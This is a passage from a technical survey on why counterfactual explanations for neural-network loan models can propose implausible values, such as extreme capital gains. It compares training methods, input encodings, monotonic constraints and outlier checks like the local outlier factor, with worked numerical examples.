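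If the search returns a capital gain of 50,000, this loss lowers the approval score at 50,000. No other method discussed so far corrects the network at the values the search exploits. But the correction also relies on the assumption that any value rare among approved applicants is suspect.

For a linear classifier, Altmeyer and colleagues derive that the second term's gradient with respect to the target label's coefficient on a feature is x′ − x⁺, the counterfactual's value for that feature minus the approved applicant's. Of the lender's 1,000 approved applicants, 69 have a gain of 5,000, so the average gain is 345. Any counterfactual with a gain above 345 therefore pushes the coefficient down on average, including one with a gain of exactly 5,000. The network would learn to rely less on capital gains even if they do improve an applicant's chances. The ordinary classification loss opposes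 this, and the outcome depends on λ_div.

The experiments compared small networks with and without the method on four artificial datasets, four real tables and one set of handwritten digits. The table below gives the reduction in two measures of implausibility. The first is the average distance between a counterfactual and real rows with the new label. The second compares the whole set of counterfactuals with all of those rows. The last column gives the share of searches that reached the new label.

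| Dataset | Reduction in average distance | Reduction in mismatch between the sets | Successful searches, ordinary / counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate clusters | 26% | 51% | 100% / 100% |
| Concentric circles | 59% | 94% | 51% / 100% |
| Crescents | 20% | 8% (not significant) | 100% / 100% |
| Overlapping clusters | −2% (not significant) | −28% (not significant) | 98% / 86% |
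| Adult | 0.2% (not significant) | 34% | 99% / 68% |
| California house prices | 11% | 63% | 100% / 100% |
| Credit card defaults | 10% | 50% | 100% / 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11% | 25% | 100% / 94% |
| Handwritten digits | 6% | −70% (not significant) | 100% / 100% |

The gains on real tables are consistent but modest by the distance measure. Adult, the dataset with the well-known zero-inflated columns, shows no significant gain by that measure. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that its many categorical features kept the search from producing enough valid counterfactuals during training, leaving few for the second term to use. This explanation is plausible, but they don't test it separately.

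The 34% reduction on Adult in the other measure is harder to interpret. Both measures cover only successful searches, which were 99% of searches on the ordinary network and 68% on the other. The failed searches may be the ones that would have produced the least plausible counterfactuals. Longer searches would succeed more often, as Altmeyer and colleagues point out, but they might also go further from the data. The average distance also has the weakness already described for Zagorac's thesis, where a gain of 2,500 scored better than one of 5,000.

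It is also unclear whether the training searches ever went beyond the data. The paper's appendix describes limits for each column, set at the observed range or three standard deviations either side of the mean, whichever is wider, but the list of final settings gives the limits for all the tables as "none". If the described limits were applied to the lender, the upper limit would be 5,000. The search would never reach 50,000 during training, so the loss would never lower the score there.

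The method can also reduce a network's reliance on features that people can't change. When Altmeyer and colleagues protected age in the real-world datasets, the counterfactuals required 66% less change on Give Me Some Credit and 44% less on the house prices, but 18% more on credit card defaults. The networks also resisted adversarial attacks much better. Accuracy on unaltered data was mostly stable, but it fell substantially on Give Me Some Credit.

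### Low confidence on noise

Instead of correcting the network where a search happens to go, engineers can train it to be unsure about anything unfamiliar. Hein and colleagues proposed two ways to do this for images. Confidence enhancing data augmentation, or CEDA, minimises

(1/N)·Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ·E[max_k log p_k(Z)],

where Z is a noise image and p_k(Z) is the predicted probability of class k. The second term is smallest when all classes are equally probable.

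Adversarial confidence enhanced training, or ACET, replaces each noise image with the nearby image that makes the network most confident:

(1/N)·Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ·E[max over ‖u − Z‖ ≤ ε of max_k log p_k(u)].

Half the noise images were training images with their pixels shuffled, and half were random values. All of them were then blurred. Noise made up 50% of each training batch, and ε was 0.3. The results below are for networks trained on ten classes of small photographs, so the lowest possible confidence is 10%.

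| Images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs of the ten classes | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Noise | 83% | 10% | 10% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 99% | 11% |
| House numbers | 80% | 33% | 26% |
| Photographs of other objects | 76% | 76% | 76% |

Both methods lowered the classifier's confidence on noise without reducing its accuracy on real photographs. Only ACET withstood a search for high-confidence images near the noise, and a counterfactual search is a search of this kind. Neither method had any effect on photographs of other objects. The equivalent in tabular data would be an unfamiliar applicant whose values look ordinary in most columns.

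The networks also remained overconfident outside the range of valid images. With ACET, the network trained on small photographs reached 99.9% confidence at a median scaling factor of 45.3, compared with 8.1 without it. For a network trained on 100 classes of photographs, the factor stayed at 9.9. Hein and colleagues conclude that this kind of training can't prevent high confidence far from the data, as their theorem implies.

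### From noise images to extreme capital gains

Three things change when engineers apply this to a table.

Noise can cover the whole range of valid pixel values, but capital gains have no maximum. If the lender's artificial rows have gains up to 100,000, the network can learn to give low-confidence predictions up to that point and then become confident again beyond it.

CEDA and ACET assume that the noise and the real data hardly overlap. This is reasonable for images, because a noise image is certain not to show a digit or a dog, but an artificial table row with a gain of 50,000 could describe a real person who applies next week. Creating noise by shuffling a table's columns would break the assumption, because many of the shuffled rows would describe ordinary applicants.

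The most serious difference is that, for a lender, complete uncertainty between two labels means a 50% chance of approval, which is right on the decision boundary, as with radial basis function networks. In the network with c = −0.6, an applicant with a gain of 50,000 had almost no chance of approval, so no search would have stopped there. After CEDA, her chance would be about 50%, and a tiny error toward approval would turn the gain into a counterfactual.

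The lender could instead train the network to predict 10%, the approval rate among all applicants, on the artificial rows. This would keep the search away from those rows, but 10% is also a claim about people with large gains. Under the rule that counts gains only up to 5,000, the correct prediction at 50,000 is about 69%. A prediction of 50% or 10% can serve as a warning that data are missing, but neither is an estimate of how such applicants would fare.

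### An extra class for unfamiliar inputs

A network can avoid this problem if it has a third answer. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, add a class for unfamiliar inputs and train it on unrelated images. An ordinary class score is a weighted sum of the activations G_j in the last hidden layer. The extra class uses their squares:

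s_extra(x) = Σ_j w_j·G_j(x)² + b, with every w_j > 0.

If the activations grow in proportion to distance, the ordinary scores grow at most linearly and the extra score grows quadratically. Rashid and colleagues prove that the probability of an ordinary class can then never approach 1 as an input moves away from the data. For ReLU networks, they also prove that the extra class eventually has the highest probability in almost any direction. The second proof assumes that the activations grow without limit. If every unit that responds to capital gains outputs zero at high values, the activations stop changing and the extra class may never become the most probable.

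One test of the method used noise images moved very far from the data, by a distance factor of 10,000, with each detector set to accept 95% of real images. On all five datasets, ordinary networks accepted at least 99.4% of the distant images, while networks with the squared class accepted none. Networks with an extra class but no squares accepted anywhere from 0% to 100%. On more realistic unfamiliar images, both kinds of extra class did about equally well, so the squares matter mainly far from the data.

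This is an improvement for the lender, because a search for "approve" can't stop where the network's output is "unfamiliar". But the guarantee doesn't set how far from the data the "unfamiliar" region begins. Suppose the score for refusal is 0, the score for approval is 0.3z − 2.2 and the score for the extra class, "unfamiliar", is 0.003z² − 5, where z is the standardised gain. The extra class then wins only above a gain of about 54,000, so the network still approves the applicant at 50,000. If the factor 0.003 were 0.01, the extra class would win above about 19,000. The artificial training rows determine this factor. In this example, the extra class also can't flag the gap between 0 and 5,000, because z² is smaller there than at 5,000, where there are real applicants.

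Rashid and colleagues tested only images. To use their method on a table, someone would have to create artificial rows for it and decide what happens to a real applicant whom the network places in the extra class.

### Uncertainty about the last layer

Bayesian methods need no artificial rows. They replace each fixed weight with a range of values that fit the data reasonably well, then average the predictions over that range. Doing this for a whole network takes a lot of computation. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) prove that doing it for the last layer is enough.

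Let φ be the activations that enter the last layer, μ the trained weights and Σ the covariance matrix that describes the uncertainty about them. The averaged prediction is approximately the logistic function of

μᵀφ / √(1 + (π/8)·φᵀΣφ).

The numerator is the ordinary logit. Far from the data, it and the denominator both grow in proportion to distance, so the ratio approaches a fixed value. The confidence cannot exceed the logistic function of ‖μ‖/√((π/8)·λ_min), where λ_min, the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, measures the uncertainty in the best-determined direction.

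Engineers can estimate Σ without retraining the network by using a Laplace approximation, which is based on the curvature of the loss around the trained weights. If the loss curves sharply as a weight changes, the data determine that weight well.

Its effect on the lender's networks varies greatly. In the network with a slope of 0.022 and a standard error of 0.03, the probability of approval can't rise above about 76%, however large the gain. In the network with a slope of 0.3, the standard error from the 100 applicants is about 0.02, which is much smaller relative to the slope. If the slope is the only uncertain weight, the probability at a gain of 50,000 is still above 99.9999%. The limit is below 100%, as the theorem guarantees, but too close to 100% to be useful.

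The result changes if the network also contains the unit that switches on at 5,025. The data give no information about its weight c, so the uncertainty about c stays as large as engineers initially assumed. With an assumed standard deviation of 1 and c = 0, the probability of approval at 50,000 drops from almost 100% to about 62%. This lower confidence is appropriate, but it depends on the network happening to have such a unit. A larger assumed standard deviation lowers the confidence further, though Kristiadi and colleagues warn that it also lowers confidence on ordinary inputs.

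A more basic limitation for counterfactuals is that the method doesn't move the decision boundary. The denominator is always positive, so the new logit is zero exactly where the old one was. Kristiadi and colleagues present this as an advantage, because accuracy can't suffer, but it leaves the refused applicant's nearest counterfactual at 50,000. A search that required a probability of 80% would find nothing in the network with the shallow slope, so the lender would have to require more than a change of label to benefit from the method.

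### Good results for a rare group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group currently has the worst results:

min over θ of max over g of E_g[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)],

where E_g is the average over the training rows in group g. Engineers have to assign each training row to a group, but the network doesn't need the group for new rows. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, formed their groups by combining a label with a misleading attribute, such as water birds photographed on land.

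They found that the objective often fails by itself. A large network can fit every training row almost perfectly, which leaves no group with a high loss to improve. The method worked much better when they also stopped training early, as the accuracies for the worst group show:

| Task | Smallest group | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Group DRO with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds and land birds | 56 of 4,795 | 60.0% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
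| Hair colour in photographs | 1,387 of 162,770 | 41.1% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| Logical relations between sentences | 1,521 of 206,175 | 65.7% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

A strong L2 penalty had a similar effect on the two image tasks but didn't help on the sentence task. Without group DRO, early stopping lowered the worst group's accuracy on the bird images to 6.7%. This fits the earlier finding that penalties and short training suppress rare features first. Group DRO counteracts this by giving the rare group more weight while its results are the worst.

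Applicants with a capital gain could be such a group. An L2 penalty had held the one-layer model's prediction for them at 16%. If the objective put its full weight on this group and the bias stayed the same, that prediction would rise to about 66%. Standardising the capital-gain column had the same effect.

The choice of groups matters more for loans than for birds, because similar applicants can get different decisions, while a photograph of a water bird has one correct label. Suppose the lender copies Sagawa and colleagues and forms four groups, based on whether applicants had a capital gain and whether they were approved. If the model can't separate the 69 approved applicants with a gain from the 31 refused ones, the lowest worst-group loss comes from predicting 50% for all of them. The same applies to everyone without a gain. The method would therefore erase the effect of capital gains,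 which makes sense only if that effect is spurious.

With only two groups, gain and no gain, the model can learn the correct 69% for people with a gain. But decisions about them are harder to predict, so this group has the higher loss even when its predictions are right. Any prediction up to about 45% for everyone else, whose true rate is 9%, would then leave the objective no worse. The lender would need to check the predictions for applicants without a gain separately.

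Sagawa and colleagues also suggest adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of rows in the group and C is a constant that engineers tune. This gives priority to small groups because their results tend to be worse on new data than on the training data. The addition for the 31 refused applicants with a gain would be 17 times as large as for the 8,969 without one. A group for gains above 5,000 would have no rows, so the method would have no loss to calculate or reduce.

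## Can encoding or shape constraints limit the effect of extreme values?

Engineers can also change the number that reaches the network, or restrict the curves it can learn. Either can stop a capital gain of 50,000 from producing an extreme logit, without any new data. But the engineers then decide how much a large gain should count, and several of these methods also make the network approve people with small gains of a size that doesn't appear in the records.

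### One column for whether, another for how much

A single capital-gain column merges two questions: whether an applicant has a gain at all, and how large it is. The lender can separate them by replacing the column with two. The first, d, is 1 for applicants with a gain and 0 for everyone else. The second holds the logarithm of the amount g, measured from a typical gain, and is 0 for applicants without one. In a one-layer model, the logit becomes

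b + γ·d + β·d·log(g/5,000),

where γ is the effect of having a typical gain and β the effect of its size.

The lender's 100 applicants with a gain provide fairly good evidence about γ. Comparing their approval rate of 69% with the 10% for similar applicants without a gain gives γ = 3.0, with a standard error of about 0.2. The true approval rate for a gain of 5,000 is therefore probably between 59% and 77%. These applicants provide no evidence about β, because all their gains are 5,000 and log(5,000/5,000) is zero. The data give β no gradient, so a penalty on large weights shrinks it to zero, and the model also predicts 69% for a gain of 50,000.

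This depends on measuring the logarithm from 5,000. If engineers use log(g) instead, the second column is 8.5 for all 100 applicants and rises and falls with the first. Training then splits the effect of 3.0 between the two columns, giving most of it to the column with the larger numbers. As a result, the classifier predicts 83% at 50,000.

Two columns are more useful when the amounts vary. Suppose 50 of the applicants had a gain of 2,000, the other 50 had 8,000, and the lender approved about 69% of each group. Having a gain raises the approval rate, but its size doesn't matter. A logistic regression with a single column has to fit a straight line through zero, 2,000 and 8,000. It predicts a 22% chance of approval at 2,000, 81% at 8,000 and almost 100% at 50,000. With two columns, it predicts 69% at all three amounts.

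The data still only weakly constrain the approval rate at a gain of 50,000. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 31% to 92% if the logit is linear in the logarithm of the gain, and from 0.4% to 99.9% if the logit is linear in the gain itself. Using the logarithm narrows the interval because it means assuming that going from 5,000 to 50,000 changes the logit only as much as going from 500 to 5,000.

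Separate columns also create a problem for the counterfactual search. With β at zero, the model predicts 69% for any gain, so it would approve the refused applicant if she had a gain of 1. Engineers can prevent this explanation by limiting the search to zero or amounts at least as large as the smallest recorded gain. The search also has to change the original gain and recalculate both columns from it, or it could set d to 0 and still enter an amount.

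### What the network receives for a gain of 50,000

Other methods keep a single column and compress it. Five common ones are:

- a logarithm, usually of 1 plus the gain, so that zero stays zero;
- hard clipping, which replaces anything above a limit with the limit;
- a quantile transform, which replaces each value with its rank in the training data;
- binning, which replaces each value with the interval that contains it;
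- smooth clipping, which bends large values towards a limit that they never reach.

A popular formula for smooth clipping is z/√(1 + (z/3)²), where z is the scaled value. It hardly changes values near zero and keeps the output between −3 and 3.

The table compares these methods with ordinary standardisation, on the assumption that the logit is linear in the transformed value and equals −2.2 for the refused applicant without a gain and 0.8 at a gain of 5,000. In a real network, the logit can be nonlinear between these points.

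| Encoding | Input at 0 | Input at 5,000 | Input at 50,000 | Probability of approval at 50,000 | Smallest gain that gets her approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardisation | −0.10 | 9.95 | 100.4 | almost 100% | 3,700 |
| Logarithm | 0 | 8.52 | 10.82 | 83% | 520 |
| Hard clipping at 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 69% | 3,700 |
| Quantile transform | 0 | 1 | 1 | 69% | any gain |
| Two bins, "none" and "some" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 69% | any gain |
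| Standardisation, then smooth clipping | −0.10 | 2.87 | 3.00 | 72% | 1,500 |

All five methods remove the extreme prediction at 50,000. Smooth clipping shrinks the distance between 5,000 and 50,000 from 90 to 0.13, so the network receives nearly the same input for both. Without clipping, the logits of the lender's three equally good networks differed by up to 54 at 50,000. With smooth clipping, they would differ by less than 0.1 if the unit that separates the networks kept the same weights.

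The last column is less reassuring, because the smallest gain that gets the applicant approved ranges from almost nothing to 3,700, and the lender has no records in that range. The quantile transform is especially abrupt. It maps a gain of 1 to about 0.99, almost the same value it gives a gain of 5,000, because 99% of applicants have gains smaller than 1.

The effect is clearer in the case that produced the counterfactual of 50,000, where the lender had approved only 12 of the 100 applicants with a gain. With hard clipping, ranks, bins or smooth clipping, the refused applicant's chance of approval stays at about 12% however large her gain. With the logarithm, she would need a gain of about 10^37 to be approved. A search that can change only the gain would therefore find no realistic counterfactual. This result is correct if the lender gives large gains no more weight than moderate ones, but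 wrong if it counts them in full.

Engineers often standardise a feature again after transforming it. This returns 0 and 5,000 to −0.10 and 9.95, because those two standardised values depend only on how rare gains are. Only the unseen value of 50,000 changes, and after a logarithm it becomes 12.7 instead of 100.4.

When a numerical feature is divided into buckets, zero needs its own bucket. *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (Vo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) divides numerical features into equal-sized buckets, partly to make it harder to identify people from their explanations. To get a prediction from a classifier that expects numbers, it replaces each bucket of a changeable feature with its midpoint. With ten buckets of equal width between 0 and 5,000, a gain of 5,000 would become 4,750, and the refused applicant's own zero would become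 250. The search would never propose 50,000, but 250 and 4,750 are both in the gap.

### RealMLP's scaling when most values are zero

*Better by Default* (Holzmüller, Grinsztajn and Steinwart, 2024) uses the smooth-clipping formula in RealMLP, a neural network for tabular data designed to work well without tuning. Before clipping, RealMLP applies robust scaling, which subtracts each column's median and divides by its interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. A few huge values barely affect the median or the interquartile range, so the scaling doesn't squeeze the ordinary values together.

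In the lender's column, both percentiles are zero, so RealMLP cannot divide by their difference and multiplies by 2/(maximum − minimum) instead. This scales a gain of 5,000 to 2 and a gain of 50,000 to 20, which clipping then reduces to 1.66 and 2.97. The distance between the clipped values is 1.30, ten times as large as with standardisation and smooth clipping. Under the table's assumptions, the model predicts a 96% chance of approval at 50,000 instead of 72%.

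The fallback also depends on the largest value in the column, a dependence that robust scaling is meant to avoid. If one applicant had a gain of 50,000, the input for a gain of 5,000 would fall from 1.66 to 0.20.

A slightly less sparse column can have the opposite problem. If 26% of applicants had a gain, the 75th percentile would be one of the smallest gains, for example 100. A gain of 5,000 would then become 50 after scaling and 2.995 after clipping, and all larger gains would have almost the same value. Whether the network can distinguish between gains may therefore depend on whether 24% or 26% of applicants have one.

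Bounded inputs don't guarantee a flat prediction either. RealMLP passes each numerical feature through a small set of cosine functions with learned frequencies, so its output can still rise or fall between 1.66 and 2.97, where the lender has no data. RealMLP limits predictions to the range seen in training for numerical outcomes, but not for class probabilities.

Holzmüller and colleagues tested the scaling and clipping separately, using a simplified RealMLP on 71 classification and 47 regression datasets. The table gives the increase in error compared with their own method.

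| Preprocessing | Increase in error, classification | Increase in error, regression |
|---|---|---|
| Robust scaling and smooth clipping | 0% | 0% |
| Robust scaling only | 0.5% (not significant) | 9.5% |
| Standardisation and smooth clipping | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Standardisation only | 2.1% | 8.8% |
| Quantile transform | 2.3% | 6.3% |

Smooth clipping makes a large difference for regression and a small one for classification. One likely reason is that regression scores use squared errors, which a few very inaccurate predictions can dominate, whereas a classifier that is far too confident about one row still makes only one mistake. The comparison probably favours RealMLP somewhat, because Holzmüller and colleagues also used these datasets to design it. The same preprocessing reduced the error of TabR, a network that looks up similar training rows, in all four groups of datasets, but it made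 a standard network worse in two.

These tests measure average error on randomly chosen rows from the same tables. They are good evidence that clipping does little harm to ordinary predictions, but they weren't designed to measure what a network predicts at ten times the largest training value.

### When preprocessing removes the rare values

*Tab-TRM* (Padayachy, Richman and Wüthrich, 2026) also adopts RealMLP's smooth clipping, in an insurance model for French motor claims. It defines the scaling for columns whose minimum, quartiles and maximum all differ, and adds "safeguards against degeneracies" for other columns. Mostly-zero columns fall into the second group, so their treatment depends entirely on the safeguards.

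They then apply piecewise linear encoding, which divides a column at its quantiles and records how far a value extends through each interval. In the lender's column, every decile up to the 90th percentile is zero. Merging the duplicates leaves one interval, from 0 to 5,000, so the encoding is the same as dividing by 5,000.

*Tabular Numeric Stretch Transformation* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related method that stretches the parts of a column's range where the outcome changes quickly. It maps the range from the training minimum to the training maximum onto 0 to 1. Engineers have to decide how to map values above the maximum. Clipping maps 50,000 to 1, the same as 5,000, while continuing the last line segment maps 50,000 to 10.

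A harsh clip can delete a rare feature. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models on up to 3,030 datasets. It treated numerical columns with few distinct values as categories and clipped all the others to the range between their 5th and 95th percentiles. In the Adult data, 95.3% of capital losses are zero, so the 95th percentile is also zero. This clip would turn the whole column into zeros, and no model could learn from the losses. The capital-gain column, with 91.7% zeros, would keep some of its variation. A benchmark with this preprocessing can't show which models handle very rare amounts well.

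Some tabular foundation models clip outliers internally. In *RoFE*, Qiao, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain that TabICL first standardises each column using the labelled rows. Later steps include clipping outliers and, in half of the versions of the table that it averages over, a power transform, which makes skewed columns more like a bell curve. *RoFE* proves that multiplying a column by a positive constant (as in switching from pounds to pence) or adding a number to it therefore doesn't change the prediction. A logarithm can still change the prediction, because it alters the relative distances between values. In the lender's column, 5,000 is 9.95 standard deviations above the mean. If clipping starts below that, 5,000 and 50,000 become identical, but if it starts higher, some difference remains.

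### What a zero stands for

A zero in the capital-gain column can mean that the applicant made a sale without a profit, that the field was blank, or that she sold nothing and the question doesn't apply to her. A network that receives 0 in all three cases has to treat them alike, even if the lender treats them differently.

*Why Not to Use Zero Imputation?* explains mathematically why filling blanks with zeros shifts a network's output. In the simplest case, a network without biases or activation functions, the expected output is proportional to

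(average input) × (share of entries present).

If an applicant answers half as many questions, the expected output halves, whatever the answers are. For ReLU and similar networks, the paper proves a lower bound that depends on the share of entries present, assuming the weights are positive on average.

Researchers randomly hid different numbers of examinations in one patient's hospital record. The network's predicted probability of death rose with the number of examinations left visible. The same kind of drift was present before training, so the network hadn't simply learned that sicker patients get more tests.

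Their correction divides each row by its number of known entries, then multiplies it by the average number, which keeps the overall scale the same. On Korean health insurance records, it improved predictions for all five diseases tested and beat ten alternatives, including filling blanks with the column's mean. The improvements were small. For diabetes, the chance of ranking a patient with the disease above one without it rose from 91.2% to 92.8%.

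This correction would distort counterfactuals if engineers counted non-zero entries instead of answered questions. Suppose the refused applicant has 12 non-zero entries out of 14, which is also the average. Adding a capital gain raises her count to 13, so the correction shrinks all her other entries by about 8%. An income of 60,000 would reach the network as about 55,400. A search intended to change only the gain would therefore also lower her income and age. Counting answered questions avoids this, because a true zero is an answer.

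In the simplified theory, the drift disappears if inputs average zero, as they do after standardisation. But a blank that becomes zero after standardisation is the same as one filled with the mean, which is how Jiang and colleagues fill missing numbers. In the lender's column, the mean is a gain of 50, which no applicant has.

A safer encoding adds one column for "not answered" and another for "not applicable", next to the indicator and the amount. RealMLP does something similar for yes/no features, which it encodes as 1 and −1, with 0 for a missing answer. With this encoding, a counterfactual search that gives the refused applicant a gain must also change "sold no assets" to "sold assets". The search shouldn't be allowed to change an answer to "not answered", because the resulting explanation might be that she would have been approved if she had left the field blank.

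### Requiring the score to rise with the gain

A monotonic constraint requires the logit never to fall as a feature rises with all other features fixed. Popular tree libraries offer this as a setting. In a ReLU network, engineers can enforce it by forbidding negative weights on every path from the feature to the output. Engineers need a reason from outside the data to impose the constraint, for example that the lender would never hold a larger gain against an applicant.

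The constraint excludes one of the lender's three equally good networks, the one whose logit decreases above 5,025 and which predicted almost no chance of approval at 50,000. It permits the other two, which predicted 69% and almost 100%, so it fixes the direction of the effect but not its size.

A constraint that keeps the slope from being negative can also make accidental counterfactuals more common than accidental refusals. Suppose capital gains have no effect on approval, and the estimated slope of the logit has a standard error of 0.03 per standard deviation, as in the example with 12 approvals. The estimate is then equally likely to be negative or positive. The constraint raises negative estimates to zero, but these errors wouldn't have affected a search for approvals. It leaves the positive estimates, which average 0.024. At that average slope, the model would approve the refused applicant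 at a gain of about 46,000.

To limit the size of the effect, engineers can use a model with bounded shape functions. A generalised additive model computes the logit as

b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …,

with a separate curve f_j, called a shape function, for each feature. The lender can plot the curve for capital gains, see where it has no data, and require it to stay between 0 and some limit B. If the curve must also be monotonic, the 100 applicants fix it at about 3.0 for a gain of 5,000. With B = 5, the predicted approval rate at 50,000 can then lie anywhere between 69% and 94%. With B = 3, it is 69%. The records can't decide between these limits, because no applicant had a larger gain.

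The curve can still rise anywhere between 0 and 5,000, so the smallest counterfactual is still arbitrary. A purely additive model also can't learn that a gain matters more for some applicants than for others. That limitation may be acceptable when only a handful of applicants under 30 have a gain, since a network could easily learn a coincidental pattern from so few cases.

### Real differences between large gains

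A lender that clips gains at 5,000 treats 5,000 and 50,000 alike, both in explanations and for real applicants. Someone with a gain of 50,000 might repay a 20,000 loan all at once, but the model would still give that person a 69% chance. Collecting more records with large gains won't correct this, because a hard clip turns every gain above 5,000 into 5,000 before it reaches the network. Engineers should review the limit whenever the range of recorded gains changes.

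The lender can instead limit only the counterfactual search, for example by not letting it propose gains above 5,000. The network still receives the original values, so applicants with larger gains get predictions based on their actual gains. Those predictions may be unreliable, but the lender can send such applications to a loan officer.

Compression also makes unusual inputs harder to detect. A value of 100 standard deviations is easy to notice, but after compression it becomes 3.00, barely different from the 2.87 of applicants with a gain of 5,000. A search that measures distance on the compressed scale would place 50,000 only slightly further away than 5,000. The distance measure and any check for unusual values therefore need the original column, even if the network never receives it.

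## How can an unsupported counterfactual be recognised, and should it always be rejected?

Engineers can check each counterfactual before anyone relies on it, even if they leave the network unchanged. No common check reliably catches all four kinds of unsupported value: a capital gain beyond the records (50,000), one in the gap between recorded values (2,500), a recorded gain that hardly any similar applicant has had, and a recorded gain that contradicts another answer.

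| Check | 50,000 | 2,500 | 5,000, few similar applicants | 5,000, no assets sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest and largest value | caught | missed | missed | missed |
| Local outlier factor | caught | depends on scaling | depends on the number of neighbours | often missed |
| Density limit | caught | depends on the fitted curves | depends on the threshold | depends on the fitted curves |
| Values drawn from real rows | caught | caught | missed | usually caught |
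| Whole real rows | caught | caught | missed | caught |
| Retrained models | caught if they disagree | caught if they disagree | caught if they disagree | caught if they disagree |

### Limits on single columns

The simplest check is a range limit, which several tools apply by default, including DiCE and the gradient-based method in *GradCFA* (Sanderson, Mao and Woo, 2025). It excludes only values outside the recorded range, so it would allow a gain of 50,000 if even one applicant in the records had a gain that large.

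Range limits prevent some absurd results. *MCCE* (Redelmeier, Jullum and colleagues, 2021) shows what 13 methods returned for the same 39-year-old man in the Adult data, who had no capital loss. Two methods gave him negative losses, −146 and −22, which a minimum of zero would have excluded. A search based on Wachter and colleagues' method gave him a loss of 129, which is within the range, although nearly everyone in Adult has no loss.

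Sometimes no counterfactual exists within the limits. In the network with the shallow slope of 0.022, a gain of 5,000 gives the refused applicant only a 12% chance of approval, so a search that can change nothing but her capital gain will find no counterfactual. The lender can then truthfully tell her that no capital gain in its records would have changed the decision, which is more useful than telling her she needed a gain of 50,000.

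GradCFA also has a plausibility term based on the distances to the k nearest training rows. Sanderson and colleagues subtract the smallest distance from each one and divide by the difference between the largest and the smallest. As printed, the formula cancels the distance it should measure. The term is 0.5 whether the five nearest rows are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 away or 90.0, 90.1, 90.2, 90.3 and 90.4 away. Their software may calculate it differently, but engineers should test any plausibility score on a row that is obviously far from the data before trusting it.

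### The local outlier factor

The local outlier factor (LOF) compares how crowded the data are around a point with how crowded they are around its neighbours. Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2024), in *Manifold-Aligned Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks*, give the definition. For a chosen number of neighbours k, it amounts to

reach(x, n) = max(distance from x to n, distance from n to its own k-th nearest row),

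density(x) = 1 / (average reach from x to its k nearest rows),

LOF(x) = (average density of those k rows) / density(x).

By convention, a score of 1 or less means that x fits in with the data, and a higher score marks an outlier.

The formula fails when many rows are identical. In the lender's capital-gain column alone, with k = 20, each of the 100 applicants with a gain of 5,000 has 99 identical neighbours, so the average reach is zero and the density is 1/0. A counterfactual of exactly 5,000 has an LOF of infinity divided by infinity, which is undefined. Any other non-zero gain, whether 5,001 or 50,000, has an infinite LOF.

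Software can add a tiny constant to each average reach to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 10⁻¹⁰ and a standardised column, the LOF is 1 for a gain of 5,000, about 20 million for 5,001, 50 billion for 2,500 and 900 billion for 50,000. The scores are in a sensible order, but with a cut-off anywhere near 1, a gain of 5,001 counts as an outlier even though it is practically the same as 5,000.

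Whole rows are less often identical, because applicants also differ in age and income. The result depends on scaling. Suppose engineers use min–max scaling and give each category its own 0/1 column. Two applicants who differ only in occupation are then √2, or 1.41, apart. If this is a typical distance between neighbours, a gain of 2,500, which is 0.5 away from the nearest real gain, raises the distance only to 1.5. The LOF is about 1.06, so the row is barely an outlier. If one applicant in the records had a gain of 50,000, the 0.5 would shrink to 0.05 and the LOF to 1.0006. A gain of 5,000 for someone who sold no assets can also go undetected, because a wrong answer about selling assets adds no more distance than a different occupation.

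The number of neighbours, k, matters too. With k = 1, a single unusual applicant can make a wide range of values look normal. Suppose one applicant did have a gain of 50,000. On the gain column alone, his nearest neighbour is at 5,000, which is 45,000 away. A counterfactual of 80,000 is 30,000 away from him, but its reach is 45,000, the larger of the two distances. The applicant and the counterfactual therefore both have a density of 1/45,000, so the LOF is exactly 1 and the counterfactual passes. So does every other gain between 27,500 and 95,000. With k = 20, most of the neighbours would be the applicants at 5,000, and the check would flag 80,000.

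### Searching with an outlier limit

Most researchers calculate the LOF only after the search has finished. Tsiourvas and colleagues instead made LOF ≤ t a condition of the search. They use mixed-integer optimisation, which represents whether each ReLU unit is on or off as a yes/no variable and can in principle find the closest counterfactual exactly. The LOF condition adds n(k + 1) yes/no variables for n training rows, which is 210,000 for the lender's 10,000 rows with k = 20. The special case k = 1, which they used in their experiments, needs only n variables, or 10,000 for the lender.

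Even without the LOF condition, the exact search was too slow. On a network with six layers of 50 units, it reached the 60-second limit and returned counterfactuals far from the original rows. Tsiourvas and colleagues therefore search only the network's "live" linear regions, those that contain at least one real row that the network gives the desired label. They take the five live regions with the rows closest to the applicant and solve a much smaller problem in each.

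This restriction helps prevent extrapolation only if a region ends near the data. If one of the lender's units switches on at a gain of 5,025, the region beyond that point contains no applicants, so the search excludes it. If no unit switches between 5,000 and 50,000, both gains are in the same live region.

They tested the methods on 20 people from each of three datasets. The results below are for Adult, with networks of 50, 100 and 200 units per layer. The outliers are those that a standard LOF program flagged with its default settings.

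| Method | Average distance | Outliers | Seconds per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 0.90 / 0.83 / 0.89 | 60% / 80% / 75% | 0.6 / 0.2 / 1.0 |
| DiCE | 0.91 / 0.85 / 0.71 | 70% / 50% / 65% | 0.1 / 0.2 / 0.5 |
| Closest real row | 0.50 / 0.57 / 0.61 | 30% / 20% / 15% | 0.5 / 0.5 / 0.5 |
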